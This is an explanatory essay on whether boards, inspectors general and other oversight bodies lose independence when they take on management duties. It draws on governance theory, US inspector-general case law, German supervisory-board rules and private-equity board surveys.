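# Whether oversight bodies lose independence when they take on management duties

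## What oversight bodies do, and what counts as management

An oversight body is a board, council, committee, trust or inspector that checks the people who run an organisation. Company boards are the most familiar kind, and others include charity trustees, university governing councils, and hospital and prison inspectors. Oversight bodies normally leave management to others. Their members review what managers propose and what they have done, and can object. Occasionally, overseers take on some of the management themselves, and it is not obvious whether this weakens their checking.

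Suppose a company is preparing to sell a new medical device. A committee of three board members, none of them employees, must approve the launch before any units ship. In the spring, the executive in charge of the launch resigns, and the chief executive asks the committee to run the launch programme for the rest of the year. The members would set its budget, assign its staff, choose the suppliers and fix the date. The request is reasonable because they know the device well and nobody else is free. But in the autumn they will have to decide whether the device is fit to sell, and much of what they review will be their own work.

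Before the request, the committee had an approval right, which is the power to allow or block a decision that someone else has proposed and would carry out. The chief executive wants the committee to take on management duties too, which means proposing decisions and carrying them out, with the budgets, staff and projects this involves.

### The four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) offers a way to distinguish oversight from management by dividing a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing how to use resources and draw up contracts. Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation is carrying out the approved proposals. Monitoring is measuring how well the responsible people performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", because the same people usually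 do both, and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

At the device company, the work normally alternates between two groups. The launch executive and her staff propose a date, a price and a first market (initiation). The committee reads the safety file and answers yes, no or not yet (ratification). The staff then sign the suppliers, train the sales force and ship the device (implementation). Six months later, the committee compares returns and injury reports with what the staff had promised, and the board considers the result when it sets the executive's bonus (monitoring). If the committee takes over the programme, the same three people would propose the launch, approve it, carry it out and evaluate it. Monitoring becomes especially awkward, because a bad evaluation could hurt only the standing of the committee members who give it.

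Fama and Jensen want control kept apart from management when managers bear little of the loss from their own mistakes. In any business, someone bears the difference between the money that comes in and the payments the business has promised to make. Fama and Jensen call these people the residual claimants; in a company with traded shares, they are the shareholders. In a small firm, the owner is usually the manager too. If she launches a bad product, she loses her own money, and she already knows most of what there is to know about the business, so dividing the four steps among several people would cost more than it saves. The hired manager of a large company bears only a small part of the loss. She may launch early to earn a bonus, or continue a weak project because her reputation depends on it, so the shareholders need someone else to ratify and monitor her decisions.

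A second consideration is that the relevant knowledge in a large organisation is scattered among many employees, so it makes sense to let those who have it propose and carry out decisions, and to let others check them. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that a clerk who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

As evidence, Fama and Jensen compared companies with traded shares, large professional partnerships, customer-owned financial firms such as mutual insurers, and nonprofits, and found some form of board at the top of nearly all of them. The one donor-financed exception they knew of was the Roman Catholic Church, where parish councils only advise. They argued that priests' vows and specialised training partly make up for the missing board. The comparison is decent evidence that separating oversight from management is common and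 lasts, but it does not measure how much worse a body performs when it combines the two. Part of the argument is also hard to refute. Where a chief executive seems to dominate a company, Fama and Jensen allow that separation may have broken down, in which case they expect the company to suffer, but they think it more likely that the executive is good at working with the board.

Their rule is also milder than a ban. They wrote that a person may manage some decisions and control others, so long as nobody holds "exclusive management and control rights over the same decisions." On this reading, the rule applies to each decision separately, so the device committee could run a recruitment drive in the spring and rule on the launch in the autumn without any breach. The word "exclusive" leaves room even within a single decision. If the committee ran the launch and the full board then had to confirm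 the committee's approval, the arrangement would not clearly break the rule.

### Degrees of involvement

Overseers can have different levels of involvement in a company's work, from reading a monthly report to taking a job there. The table ranks six of these levels, from least to most involved.

| Degree of involvement | At the device company | Oversight or management |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | The committee reads a monthly summary of test results | Oversight |
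| Advising | A member tells the launch executive that the price is too high, and she is free to ignore it | Disputed |
| Holding an approval right | The committee can refuse to let the device ship | Oversight |
| Designing a procedure | The committee writes the test that the device must pass | Disputed |
| Directing staff | The committee tells the engineers what to work on this week | Management |
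| Holding an executive post | A member becomes head of the launch | Management |

Directing staff and holding an executive post are clearly implementation, and reading reports is monitoring. An approval right is ratification in form, but how a body uses it also matters. If a committee sends a plan back five times, until it contains the date and price the committee wanted all along, the committee has in effect written the plan.

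Advice is harder to classify as either oversight or management. *Board and Management Roles* (2026), by staff at the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, lists strategic adviser as one of a board's three roles, alongside decision-maker and oversight body. *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards* (Chen, 2008) presents a formal model in which more intensive advising makes a board worse at monitoring and raises agency costs, which are roughly what owners lose when managers serve their own ends plus the cost of restraining them. The model shows that a conflict can arise, but not that it usually does. Still, it explains why advice is hard to count as oversight. An adviser has less power than someone with a veto but is involved earlier, while the plan is still taking shape, so part of the plan she later oversees may be her own.

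It is also unclear whether designing procedures counts as oversight or management. Fama and Jensen count accounting and budgeting systems among the rules that keep managers in check, which would make designing them part of control. The legal scholar George Dent, however, in *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board* (1981), listed as an open question whether a board that only monitors should choose the company's accounting procedures. At the device company, writing a test in advance gives the committee a standard to hold the staff to. But if the device passes and then injures a patient, the committee must ask whether its own test was any good.

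In practice boards take part in making plans far more often than in carrying them out. In *Evolving lines of responsibility between the board and the management*, Cooper, Lamm and colleagues reported a survey of 101 American public companies by Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance. Among companies with a market value above $10 billion, 77% said that the board or one of its committees was always or regularly involved in developing strategy for mergers and acquisitions, as did 94% of those between $2 billion and $10 billion. Only 21% of the larger companies and none of the smaller ones said the same about carrying out a sustainability strategy. The two questions cover different subjects, only 60 to 70 companies answered them, and "involved" could mean anything from discussing a strategy to drafting it. Even so, the answers suggest that many boards take part in initiation, a step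 that Fama and Jensen assign to managers.

The line between oversight and management also shifts with events. NACD staff note that boards get more involved in operations during a crisis, a major expansion or a change of strategy. The device committee received its request at such a time, when an executive's departure had left a gap.

### Formal independence and independence of mind

In discussions of oversight, "independent" has two meanings. Formal independence means having no employment, financial or family ties to the people under scrutiny. Independence of mind means being willing to judge on the evidence and to act against those people when the evidence calls for it. Formal independence can be checked from a list of a director's jobs, contracts and relatives, but independence of mind shows only in how the director acts, and often only in a dispute.

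American rules have focused on directors' ties to the company, and they have become stricter. Gordon (2007) recounts in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* that in 1962 the New York Stock Exchange accepted a description of an outside director as anyone outside management, so the company's own banker or lawyer could qualify. By 1977, as Dent records, the exchange required audit committees whose members had no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment.

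A person can satisfy such a test and still be reluctant to object. Dent described some outside directors who were friends of the chief executive and others who ran their own companies. He wrote that the second group expected their own boards to stay quiet, and so stayed quiet on other companies' boards. He also cited a survey in which over 36% of industrial companies reported having "fired" directors. Courts have sometimes considered how directors behave as well as what ties they have. In *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a board's defence against a hostile bidder. According to Gordon, the judges gave weight to the independence of eight of the thirteen directors, and to the private meetings those eight held with one another and with the company's financial advisers and lawyers.

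The distinction matters for the device committee because running the launch need not create any tie that a formal test would detect. Members who draw no salary and own no shares may be as independent on paper in the autumn as they were in the spring, but their willingness to find fault with the programme may have changed.

### Three situations that look alike

Critics who say a board lacks independence may be objecting to different arrangements. Sometimes overseers have taken on management duties, as at the device company, and this report is about that arrangement. Sometimes managers sit on the oversight body. Sometimes the oversight body does no managing and has no managers on it, but relies on managers for money or information.

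Managers on a board vote on their own proposals. Dent stressed that directors who work under the chief executive can also hardly defy him at a board meeting. Fama and Jensen nevertheless expected large companies to have several top managers on the board for their knowledge. They observed that nonprofits seldom give managers a vote, and explained the difference by the threat of takeover. An outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its board, but nobody can buy a charity, so donors need more assurance that the board is not colluding with the staff.

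Dependence on managers can weaken even a board made up entirely of outsiders. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe today's typical American board as part-time independent directors who depend on company management for information. Nearly forty years earlier, Dent had similarly complained that directors' papers came from people the chief executive controlled, and usually arrived too late for outsiders to digest. He cited an estimate that few boards met for more than thirty-six hours a year.

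These situations call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If a company removes every manager from its board, the remaining directors depend more on what managers choose to tell them. An overseer who takes on some of the work may depend less on managers for information but acquire a stake in how the work turns out. A study that compares boards with many and few executives examines managers who take part in oversight, so it provides only indirect evidence about overseers who take on management duties.

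### How American boards moved from managing to monitoring

Company boards have the longest written record on this question, partly because American state statutes once provided that the board of directors "shall" manage the company's business. Dent argued that no public company's board had ever done so, and that executives ran the business while directors approved what executives put in front of them.

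In the 1950s few people saw this as a fault. Gordon describes the boards of that period as advising boards, made up of senior officers, bankers, lawyers and suppliers whom the chief executive had picked and could trust. Directors whose job was to hold him to account would have undermined this arrangement.

Two shocks in the 1970s discredited it. The Penn Central railroad, one of the most respected companies in the country, went bankrupt, and its board turned out to have known little about its condition. Directors had approved more than $100 million in dividends in the two years before the collapse. Then the Watergate investigations led to the discovery of illegal campaign contributions and foreign bribes. Prosecutors or the securities regulator acted against more than fifty public companies, by Gordon's account, and some 400 others came forward voluntarily. Outside directors had not known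 of the payments, though senior officers often had. The phrase "corporate governance" became popular in these years, as Cheffins (2012) notes in *The History of Corporate Governance*.

The law professor Melvin Eisenberg supplied the replacement in *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976). According to Dent, Eisenberg first considered proposals to let boards actually manage, by giving them full-time directors or their own staff, and concluded that none was likely to succeed. He then considered what a part-time board could do. He found that giving advice and approving major actions mattered little, which left monitoring. In his view, the board's central task was to choose the chief executive, assess the results and replace that person if necessary. In a 1983 lecture, *Modernization of Corporate Law*, Eisenberg described both functions as having moved down a pyramid, management from the board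 to full-time executives and monitoring from the shareholders to the board.

Boards changed their membership to match. Gordon estimates that independent directors made up about 20% of the boards of large public companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. The 1950 figure is rough because he combined studies with different samples and definitions and, for the years before 1970, had to assume what share of outside directors were independent rather than affiliated. The direction of the change is clear, however. In a sample of eighty-one long-lived companies that he cites, the share of insiders fell from 49% in 1950 to 16% in 2000.

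The law changed less than the theory did. In 1974 the drafters of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state statutes, changed its wording so that others could manage a company under the board's direction, and many states followed. In Delaware, the legal home of many large companies, the *General Corporation Law* now says that a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The word "by" means that the board may still manage the company itself. *The Delaware Way*, an explanation on the state's website, likewise describes the directors' duty as "to manage or oversee the management" of the company. Eisenberg thought boards unfit to decide on long-range goals and major projects, but Dent doubted that courts would let directors give up that authority. If directors kept it, he added, the monitoring board would arguably differ from the old board only in emphasis.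 The Delaware statute therefore contains no general rule that keeps the device committee out of the launch programme.

People hold three main positions on whether oversight bodies should take on management duties. Some would keep overseers out of management altogether, because they would eventually have to judge decisions they had helped to make. Others would let overseers take part, because people who do some of the work learn things that never reach a report. A middle position allows the double role within limits, such as restricting it to a few months or having somebody else give the final approval.

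## The case for keeping overseers out of management

Supporters of a complete ban argue that a double role changes what even an honest overseer notices and is willing to report, and that outsiders can seldom see the change. If the device committee runs the launch and then approves the product, the rest of the board receives the same signed approval whether the committee searched hard for faults and found none or barely looked. The board therefore has less reason to rely on the approval, even when it is correct.

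Supporters of a ban also distrust judging each request on its merits. Requests tend to come when an organisation is short of people, so agreeing brings an immediate benefit, such as putting somebody in charge of the launch again. The harm is that somebody may overlook a fault a year later. Overseers who weigh the two in the middle of a crisis will be inclined to say yes, so supporters prefer a fixed rule that spares them the decision.

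### Five ways a double role can weaken checking

Self-review means judging a decision or piece of work one helped to make. Suppose that in May the device committee picks a cheaper battery supplier after comparing two sets of test results. In October the safety file shows that 3 of 200 batteries overheated. An outside reviewer would probably order more tests. The committee members still find their reasons for choosing the supplier convincing, so they are more likely to attribute the three failures to chance, even though they are not concealing anything. Whether people judge their own work more gently is a question for experiments, but if they do, an overseer's good character would not prevent it.

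An overseer who shares the blame for a fault has a reason not to report it, even if he sees it clearly. Suppose a charity trustee takes charge of repairing a shelter's roof, skips the second quotation, and later learns that the builder overcharged by a third. As a trustee, he has a duty to tell the full board. He would lose nothing by reporting an employee's mistake, but this one is his own, so he may wait for a better moment or describe the overcharge as a rise in costs. The pressure is greater for larger failures, which are the ones the board most needs to know about.

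Overseers who help to manage can become loyal to the managers even when they have no mistakes of their own to hide. A hospital inspector might spend a year helping managers redesign an emergency ward, working late with them and seeing how hard they try. If she then discovered that the ward had understated its waiting times, she might phone the manager and give him a month to correct them, where a stranger would have written a report. *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (Laguarda, 2021) describes a real case involving an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates an American federal agency from the inside. In 2007 an integrity committee of the profession reported that NASA's inspector general had sought a close relationship with the agency's former head, which contributed to an appearance of compromised independence. The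 finding concerned a personal relationship, but shared work makes such relationships more likely.

Management work also takes time away from oversight, and part-time directors have little to spare. If the device committee spends thirty hours in September negotiating with suppliers, it may only skim the injury reports on an older product unrelated to the launch. The committee has no conflict of interest over the older product, so having an outsider approve the launch would not help.

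Finally, an overseer who becomes a manager may have nobody above her to check her work. The committee normally catches the launch executive's mistakes, but once it does her job, its own mistakes go uncaught unless the full board steps in. In government, this can also affect outsiders. A company that thinks an agency's investigators have treated it unfairly can complain to the agency's inspector general, but if the inspector general's own staff carried out the investigation, the company has to complain to the same office that investigated it. Justice Department lawyers made this point in 1989, when the Labor Department's inspector general wanted to conduct certain regulatory investigations. They added that an inspector general cannot criticise an agency's investigative policy if he sets it.

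Two of the five mechanisms, lost time and the lack of a superior, follow from the arrangement itself, whatever the people in it are like. The other three are claims about how people behave, and could prove weak in practice or easy to counteract. A ban is attractive partly because it deals with all five, even if no one knows which matters most.

### How American law keeps inspectors general out of management

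In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread waste and mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which administered around 300 programmes. They also found that the department's audit and investigation units were weak. Staff in those units answered to officials who ran the programmes under investigation. In January 1976 the House Committee on Government Operations recommended putting all the units under a single official who would report directly to the head of the department and have "no program operating responsibilities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress created the post that year. In 1978 it extended the model to twelve federal departments and agencies, and by August 2026 there were 70 statutory inspectors general.

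The reform combined two ideas. The first was that managers should not control the people who audit them. The Senate committee that reported on the 1978 bill wrote of an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting an official command the auditors of his own programmes. The second idea, which is the one that matters for the device committee, was that auditors should not become managers. The *Inspector General Act of 1978* called for the new offices to be "independent and objective units". It gathered existing audit and investigation units into these offices, but section 9(a)(2) bars the transfer of "program operating responsibilities" to an inspector general. Neither the Act nor the record of its passage defines that phrase.

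Congress has not given today's inspectors general the power to suspend the projects they inspect. An earlier inspector general at the State Department had that power, but Laguarda notes that he never used it, and Congress never gave it to another inspector. Today's inspectors may demand records, take sworn testimony and publish recommendations, but the agency decides whether to act on the recommendations.

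Some officials thought this separation was a mistake. Al Zuck, the Labor Department's comptroller, told the House committee that auditing was part of running a programme properly. He feared that an independent inspector would serve two masters and weaken the agency's own incentive to work well. The chairman, L. H. Fountain, replied that Congress expected agencies to look after public money whether or not an inspector was watching. He also doubted that auditors could be fully objective if they reported to the people running the programmes. Still, Zuck had identified a real difficulty, because a job the inspector is not allowed to do will go undone if the agency neglects it.

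That difficulty arose when the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, a federal agency that pays pensions to rail workers, began auditing railroads to see whether they had paid the taxes they owed. The Board itself had declined to do these audits. The inspector general subpoenaed Burlington Northern's records and asked a court to enforce the subpoena. The trial judge, McBryde (1991), refused in *Burlington Northern Railroad v. Office of Inspector General*. He found that the audit contained no element of oversight and that its purpose was to carry out the Board's programme.

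In 1993 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that inspectors general have no authority under the Inspector General Act to conduct routine compliance audits that properly belong to the agency (*Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General*, 1993). The court reasoned that an inspector general who took over such work would compromise the independence that Congress considered essential. Because the court was interpreting a statute, it did not need evidence that the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general had been lenient with the agency.

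Later events at the Railroad Retirement Board show what the separation can achieve. The Board says that since 1993 its own audit and compliance section has carried out the investigations that determine which employers and workers the railroad laws cover, though it does not attribute this to the ruling. Years later, the inspector general's office examined the section in *Railroad Retirement Board Audit Compliance Section Did Not Provide Adequate Audit*, which made four recommendations and estimated that about $1.4 million could be put to better use. Management rejected the recommendation tied to that estimate, and the inspector general's office has kept it open. If the inspector general had been doing the section's work, his office would have been criticising its own audits.

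*Truckers United for Safety v. Mead* concerned a joint project between an inspector general and his agency. In 1998 the Department of Transportation's motor carrier office reviewed whether five trucking companies were complying with safety rules. The department's inspector general, Kenneth Mead, opened criminal investigations of the same companies, as Transport Topics reported in *Court Restricts DOT IG in Trucking Investigations*. The companies sued. In June 2001 the appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that the inspector general could investigate how the department administered its programmes, but could not investigate companies "as part of enforcing motor carrier safety regulations" (Truck News, *Court: Scrutiny of truckers out of bounds*). That enforcement was central to the agency's own operations. The judges did not object to honest cooperation between an inspector general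 and an agency, but thought this project went beyond it.

By then Congress had passed the Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act of 1999, after the companies had sued. The department had requested the law to clarify the inspector's authority. The trial judge, Hogan (2000), in *Truckers United for Safety v. Mead*, took further written arguments on the Act and concluded that it gave the inspector new authority. The appeals court reversed that conclusion and declined to interpret the Act, because no case before it rested on that law. After the ruling, the truckers' lawyer told Heavy Duty Trucking that the Act gave the inspector no power to investigate, while a statement from the inspector's spokesman suggested that the investigations would continue. Laguarda reads the Act as changing the inspector's powers, and he reports that the office was still investigating trucking and bus companies in 2019.

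The American ban is therefore a default that Congress can lift for a particular inspector. It also depends on why an inspector does something, not just on what he does. In *Winters Ranch Partnership v. Viadero* (1997), the Fifth Circuit upheld an inspector's subpoena because he wanted to test how well an agency was running a programme. The judges wrote that he was free to imitate the agency's own methods for that purpose. So an inspector may examine a company's books to find out whether the agency's auditors are any good, but not to do their job for them, even though the two examinations could look identical to the company.

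### Inspectors who enforce rules beside their agencies

Laguarda argues that the separation has eroded in practice. He uses "parallel enforcement" to describe work in which an inspector general and the host agency pursue the same target, usually a company or a member of the public. He describes examples at ten agencies, some authorised by Congress and others started by the inspectors general.

Laguarda bases his main argument on the difference between two kinds of independence, an inspector's freedom to choose her own cases and her separation from the agency she oversees. An inspector who chooses to join the agency's enforcement campaigns is using that freedom, but he thinks she gives up her separation. Her office now shares the agency's targets and the credit for successful cases. He expects her to give Congress less impartial information as a result. Employees with complaints may also stay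 away if they think her office is too busy or too close to management.

His clearest case is the Department of Health and Human Services, the successor to the department for which the House committee had wanted an official with no programme duties. Its inspector general now helps to direct a national programme against health care fraud, together with the Attorney General, and Congress pays a large part of the programme's money directly to the inspector's office. The office investigates suspected fraud and can bar doctors and other providers from the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid. It reported 903 such exclusions in the six months to March 2020. The department must also tell Congress every year how well the programme works, and the Secretary has delegated that report to the inspector general, whose office carries out much of the work being assessed.

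The arrangement is less direct at the Social Security Administration, where joint teams investigate suspected disability fraud. The agency funds the programme and supplies a specialist, state disability offices and local police take part, and the inspector general appoints each team's leader. In its spring 2020 report to Congress, the inspector general's office projected about $62 million in savings to which the teams had contributed over six months. If one of the office's auditors later suspected that this figure was too high, or that the teams had wrongly denied benefits to disabled people, she would have to challenge her colleagues and a number her own chief had sent to Congress.

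Laguarda acknowledges that inspectors have an answer to this. They keep auditors and investigators in separate divisions, and they can argue that catching a dishonest claimant is quite different from judging how the agency is run. He replies that both divisions report to the same inspector general. This is a good reply on shared blame, since any failure would embarrass the inspector general, whichever division found it. It is weaker on loyalty, because an auditor who never works with the agency's staff has little chance to befriend them.

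A broader objection is that inspectors ought to help agencies improve. Laguarda cites a 1994 *Inspector General Vision Statement* issued by Alice Rivlin, then a deputy director in the Executive Office of the President. It called inspectors "agents of positive change" who strive to keep improving how their agencies manage and run programmes. On this view, an inspector who only writes critical reports after the money has gone is of limited use. By 2017, besides conducting audits and investigations, nearly all inspectors general were doing some work to improve programme management.

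The 1978 Act supports this vision more than Laguarda allows. He maintains that its text settles whether inspectors are auditors or part of the machinery of government. Yet section 4 requires an inspector general to recommend policies for, and to "conduct, supervise, or coordinate", other agency activities that promote efficiency or prevent fraud. It is hard to supervise an activity without taking some part in it. Congress seems to have wanted inspectors to stay out of programmes and also to help make them work, and it left the inspectors to reconcile the two aims.

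Inspectors general can often improve an agency's management by recommending changes for the agency to carry out. John Roth, then the inspector general for homeland security, told a Senate committee in 2015 that his freedom to be independent let him act as an agent of positive change. At the same hearing he warned that an inspector who was no longer seen as independent could never be effective again. Rivlin's vision and Laguarda's conflict mainly where inspectors do the agency's work instead of advising it. Rivlin's phrase alone does not show that inspectors must join investigations of the public to improve management.

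Laguarda's ten cases show that the double role is common among federal inspectors and gives them a motive for leniency. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of proof that inspectors have been lenient. None of the cases includes a finding that an inspector softened or a fault that an inspector missed because of joint work, and many were successes on their own terms. One team that included the health inspector's staff helped to secure a twenty-year sentence in what was then the largest health care fraud the Justice Department had ever charged. However, a missed fault seldom leaves a record, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A better test, which Laguarda does not attempt, would be to compare how often inspectors criticise programmes they help to run with how often they criticise similar programmes they have no part in.

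### Why German law treats consent as oversight

German company law separates oversight from management. Under the Stock Corporation Act, a company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and checks the managers. Section 111(4) forbids transferring management to the supervisory board, although the law elsewhere allows a narrow, time-limited exception. The same subsection requires that certain kinds of transaction be subject to the supervisory board's consent.

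The law can treat a supervisory board's consent to buying a competitor as oversight, even though it resembles management, because the managers still do everything else. They find the competitor, negotiate the price, decide when to ask for consent and complete the purchase. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the supervisory board ratifies a decision that others initiate and implement. It can block the purchase but cannot choose a different company to buy instead. The managers remain responsible for the quality of the plan, and the supervisory board can hold them accountable for it.

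Requiring consent also lets the overseer intervene before a decision takes effect. An overseer who could only comment afterwards would have little effect on large decisions that are hard to reverse. A critical report on a failed purchase, for example, does not recover the money. If the device company were German, its supervisory board could hold a right to approve the launch, but it could not accept the chief executive's request to run the programme.

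American inspectors general lack the German supervisory board's right to block some management decisions, although both are kept out of management for much the same reasons. This may be partly because an inspector general works under an agency head who can already stop a bad project, whereas a German supervisory board appoints the managers and is the natural place for such a power.

A supervisory board that only consents to a decision still faces a risk of self-review. If it agreed to an expensive purchase that fails, it will share the blame and may be slow to admit that the price was too high. The risk is much smaller than if the board had run the purchase itself, because it judged one finished proposal rather than making the many choices behind it. German law allows this smaller risk so that the supervisory board can stop a bad purchase before the company pays for it.

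## The case for overseers who take part in the work

A German supervisory board can stop managers from buying a competitor, but it has to judge the purchase largely from what those managers tell it. People who want overseers to take part in management argue that overseers who stay out of it learn only what managers choose to disclose, and that no rule about members' jobs, contracts or relatives will change that.

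Suppose an engineer at the device company notices in July that the device's sensor gives false readings in a cold room. Her manager expects to fix the problem before the launch and leaves it out of the safety file. In October the three committee members read the file closely, find no reason to stop the launch, and approve it. They have formal independence, since none of them has a tie to the company, and independence of mind, since all three would stop the launch if they saw a reason to. But they cannot check the launch properly without knowing about the fault. A member who had spent July working alongside the engineers would probably have heard about it.

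Gilson and Gordon call the directors of today's public companies "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". *Director Kitchen Cabinets*, a survey of corporate directors, found that many regularly consult advisers of their own. An adviser can help a director understand a safety file, but is unlikely to know what somebody left out of it.

A poorly informed board also has trouble defending managers who are right. Gilson and Gordon are particularly concerned with activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and campaign against its strategy or executives. If the directors have only the managers' word that the strategy is sound, their support will not persuade many shareholders.

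Overseers can learn more if managers talk to them more openly, or if the overseers do enough of the work to see for themselves. A well-known economic model deals with openness, and the best-known example of directors who take part in the work comes from companies owned by private-equity firms.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Adams and Ferreira (2007), models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. They use "monitoring" in an unusual sense, to mean taking an active part in decisions, up to imposing the board's own choice. The executive likes advice because it makes the company more valuable and still leaves the decision to him. He dislikes monitoring because the board may pick a project he does not want, he enjoys being in control, and his staff may respect him less if they learn that the board overruled him.

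In an earlier working paper of the same title, Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the order of events. Shareholders first hire the chief executive and elect a board, choosing how independent it will be. The company then faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive always has relevant inside information. Sometimes the board has it too, but when it doesn't, he decides whether to share it.

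Next, the board gathers its own information about the projects and decides how hard to monitor. The harder it monitors, the more likely it is to gain control of the decision. If it gains control, it chooses the project; otherwise, it advises the executive, who then chooses. The board chooses and advises better when it can combine its own information with the executive's.

Independent boards monitor more closely in this model because directors whose careers depend on the chief executive have more to lose by opposing him. The executive takes this into account when he decides what to disclose. If he is open, he gets better advice, but the board also learns what else the company could do and is more likely to interfere. Once the board is independent enough, he does better by withholding information. Shareholders may therefore gain by electing a friendlier board, which monitors less but gets more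 information from the executive.

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler set-up. The executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 from interference. If he discloses what he knows, he receives the advice, but the board interferes with probability *m*. If he says nothing, the board neither gives useful advice nor interferes. Disclosure is worth 3 − 10*m* to him on average and silence is worth 0, so he discloses only if *m* is at most 0.3.

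Suppose *m* is 0.2. The executive expects to gain 3 from the advice and lose 2 from interference, so he tells the directors about the faulty sensor. They can now advise him on it or, if necessary, stop the launch. If *m* is 0.5, he still expects to gain 3 from the advice but to lose 5 from interference, so he doesn't tell them. These directors would be more willing than the first board to act on the fault, but they know only what is in the safety file.

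The illustration leaves out two features of Adams and Ferreira's full model that have opposite effects on disclosure. First, the board gives advice only when it has not taken over the decision, so the executive benefits from advice with probability 1 − *m*. He then discloses only if 3(1 − *m*) is at least 10*m*, which lowers the limit to about 0.23. Second, the board may interfere even when he says nothing. Only the extra interference that disclosure brings should then deter him, so he might talk to a fairly tough board.

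An executive would find it hard to trust a tough board's promise to go easy on him if he is open, because the board decides how hard to monitor after it has heard him, when it has every reason to use what he said. Electing friendly directors is a more believable commitment, since boards change their members only occasionally. Punishing silence is also difficult, because part-time directors may not know what the executive should have told them.

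Shareholders could instead change the executive's pay. Inderst and Mueller (2005) model a chief executive who hides information that would lead the board to replace him. They find that bonuses or stock options can make hiding less attractive, because they leave him little to gain by staying when he expects the company to do badly under him. Adams and Ferreira set this option aside by assuming that shareholders have already done all they can with pay. Their case for a friendly board is therefore strongest where pay cannot solve the problem and the board has no other source of information. If the device committee could get test results directly from an outside laboratory, the executive's silence would matter less and a tough committee would have less to lose.

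### One board or two

The executive's dilemma arises because his advisers can overrule him. Adams and Ferreira also consider a company with two boards, one to advise and the other to monitor. The executive can then speak freely to his advisers without giving the monitors a reason to step in. Making the monitoring board more independent does no harm in this arrangement, although the same reform can hurt shareholders when a single board does both jobs. A company with one board can partly separate the two jobs by giving some of the monitoring to an audit committee.

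A single board that both advises and monitors the executive has an advantage over two separate boards, because the information the executive shares to get advice also helps the board monitor. Adams and Ferreira find that one board can achieve the best possible result for shareholders more often than two can, although two boards are sometimes the best option when that result is unattainable. They conclude that shareholders should be free to choose between the structures where possible.

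The model supports overseers who give advice, but it gives less support to overseers who take on management duties. In the model, the executive withholds information because the board might take over his decisions, and the device committee would be taking over the whole launch. The committee would no longer depend on a launch executive for information, but it would still depend on her former staff. An engineer who expects the committee to rearrange her work whenever she reports a problem has the same reason to keep quiet as the executive in the model.

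According to *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009), the economist Bengt Holmström similarly argued that directors need executives' trust to get information, and that too much intervention destroys that trust. In *Pay Without Performance and the Managerial Power Hypothesis*, Holmström also warned against governance reforms that ignore how little boards and shareholders may know.

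In 2005 Adams looked for signs of this exchange of advice and information by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, of whom 628 replied. Directors who said that the chief executive often asked for their advice also felt better informed by management and more active in board discussions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less.

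These answers fit the model, but they have other explanations. A chief executive may ask certain directors for advice because they already know the business well. Adams also found that, on average, directors agreed that management gave them enough information. This is weak evidence against the claim that management withholds information from boards, since directors who had never heard about a faulty sensor would probably give the same answer. Statistical studies of boards suggest that monitoring and advising are both useful. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, intense monitoring helped boards with tasks such as removing weak chief executives, while a focus on advice favoured innovation.

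### What private-equity directors do differently

A private-equity firm usually aims to sell a company it buys at a profit within three to five years. Until then, the firm's partners sit on the company's board. They oversee the executives on behalf of the investors, but they also do much of the planning themselves.

Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner (2008), in *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K.*, compared private-equity boards with those of listed companies. They interviewed 20 people with experience as chairmen or chief executives who had served on both kinds of board in the previous five years. The listed companies were in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, indexes of large British companies, and the private-equity companies were typically worth more than £500 million. Three quarters of the interviewees said private-equity boards clearly added more value, and none said listed boards did. The interviewees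 also scored both kinds of board from 1 (poor) to 5 (world class).

| Area | Private-equity boards | Listed-company boards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effectiveness | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Strategic leadership | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Performance management | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Management development and succession | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Dealing with investors and other stakeholders | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Audit, compliance and risk | 3.8 | 4.2 |

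The widest gap between private-equity and listed boards was in performance management, which is close to what Fama and Jensen call monitoring. Interviewees described private-equity boards that chose a few measures of progress, often cash-related, examined one or two areas in depth at each meeting and stepped in when results fell short. Listed boards paid more attention to quarterly profits and stock-market expectations.

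Listed boards still scored higher on audit, compliance and risk, the area people most associate with oversight. Interviewees credited them with more thorough committees and a wider range of experience. But the advantage was small, and interviewees generally thought private-equity directors better understood the risks in a company's operations. The scores suggest that involved directors are better at noticing when a business is doing badly and somewhat worse at making sure it follows the rules.

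Acharya and colleagues attribute much of the difference to time. Private-equity directors other than the chairman spent an average of 54 days a year on each company, compared with 19 for their counterparts on listed boards. Both groups spent roughly 15 to 20 days in formal meetings. The private-equity directors spent another 35 to 40 days visiting sites, talking to managers and working on particular problems, while the listed directors had only three to five days for this. Partners of the private-equity firm could also ask its junior staff to analyse data.

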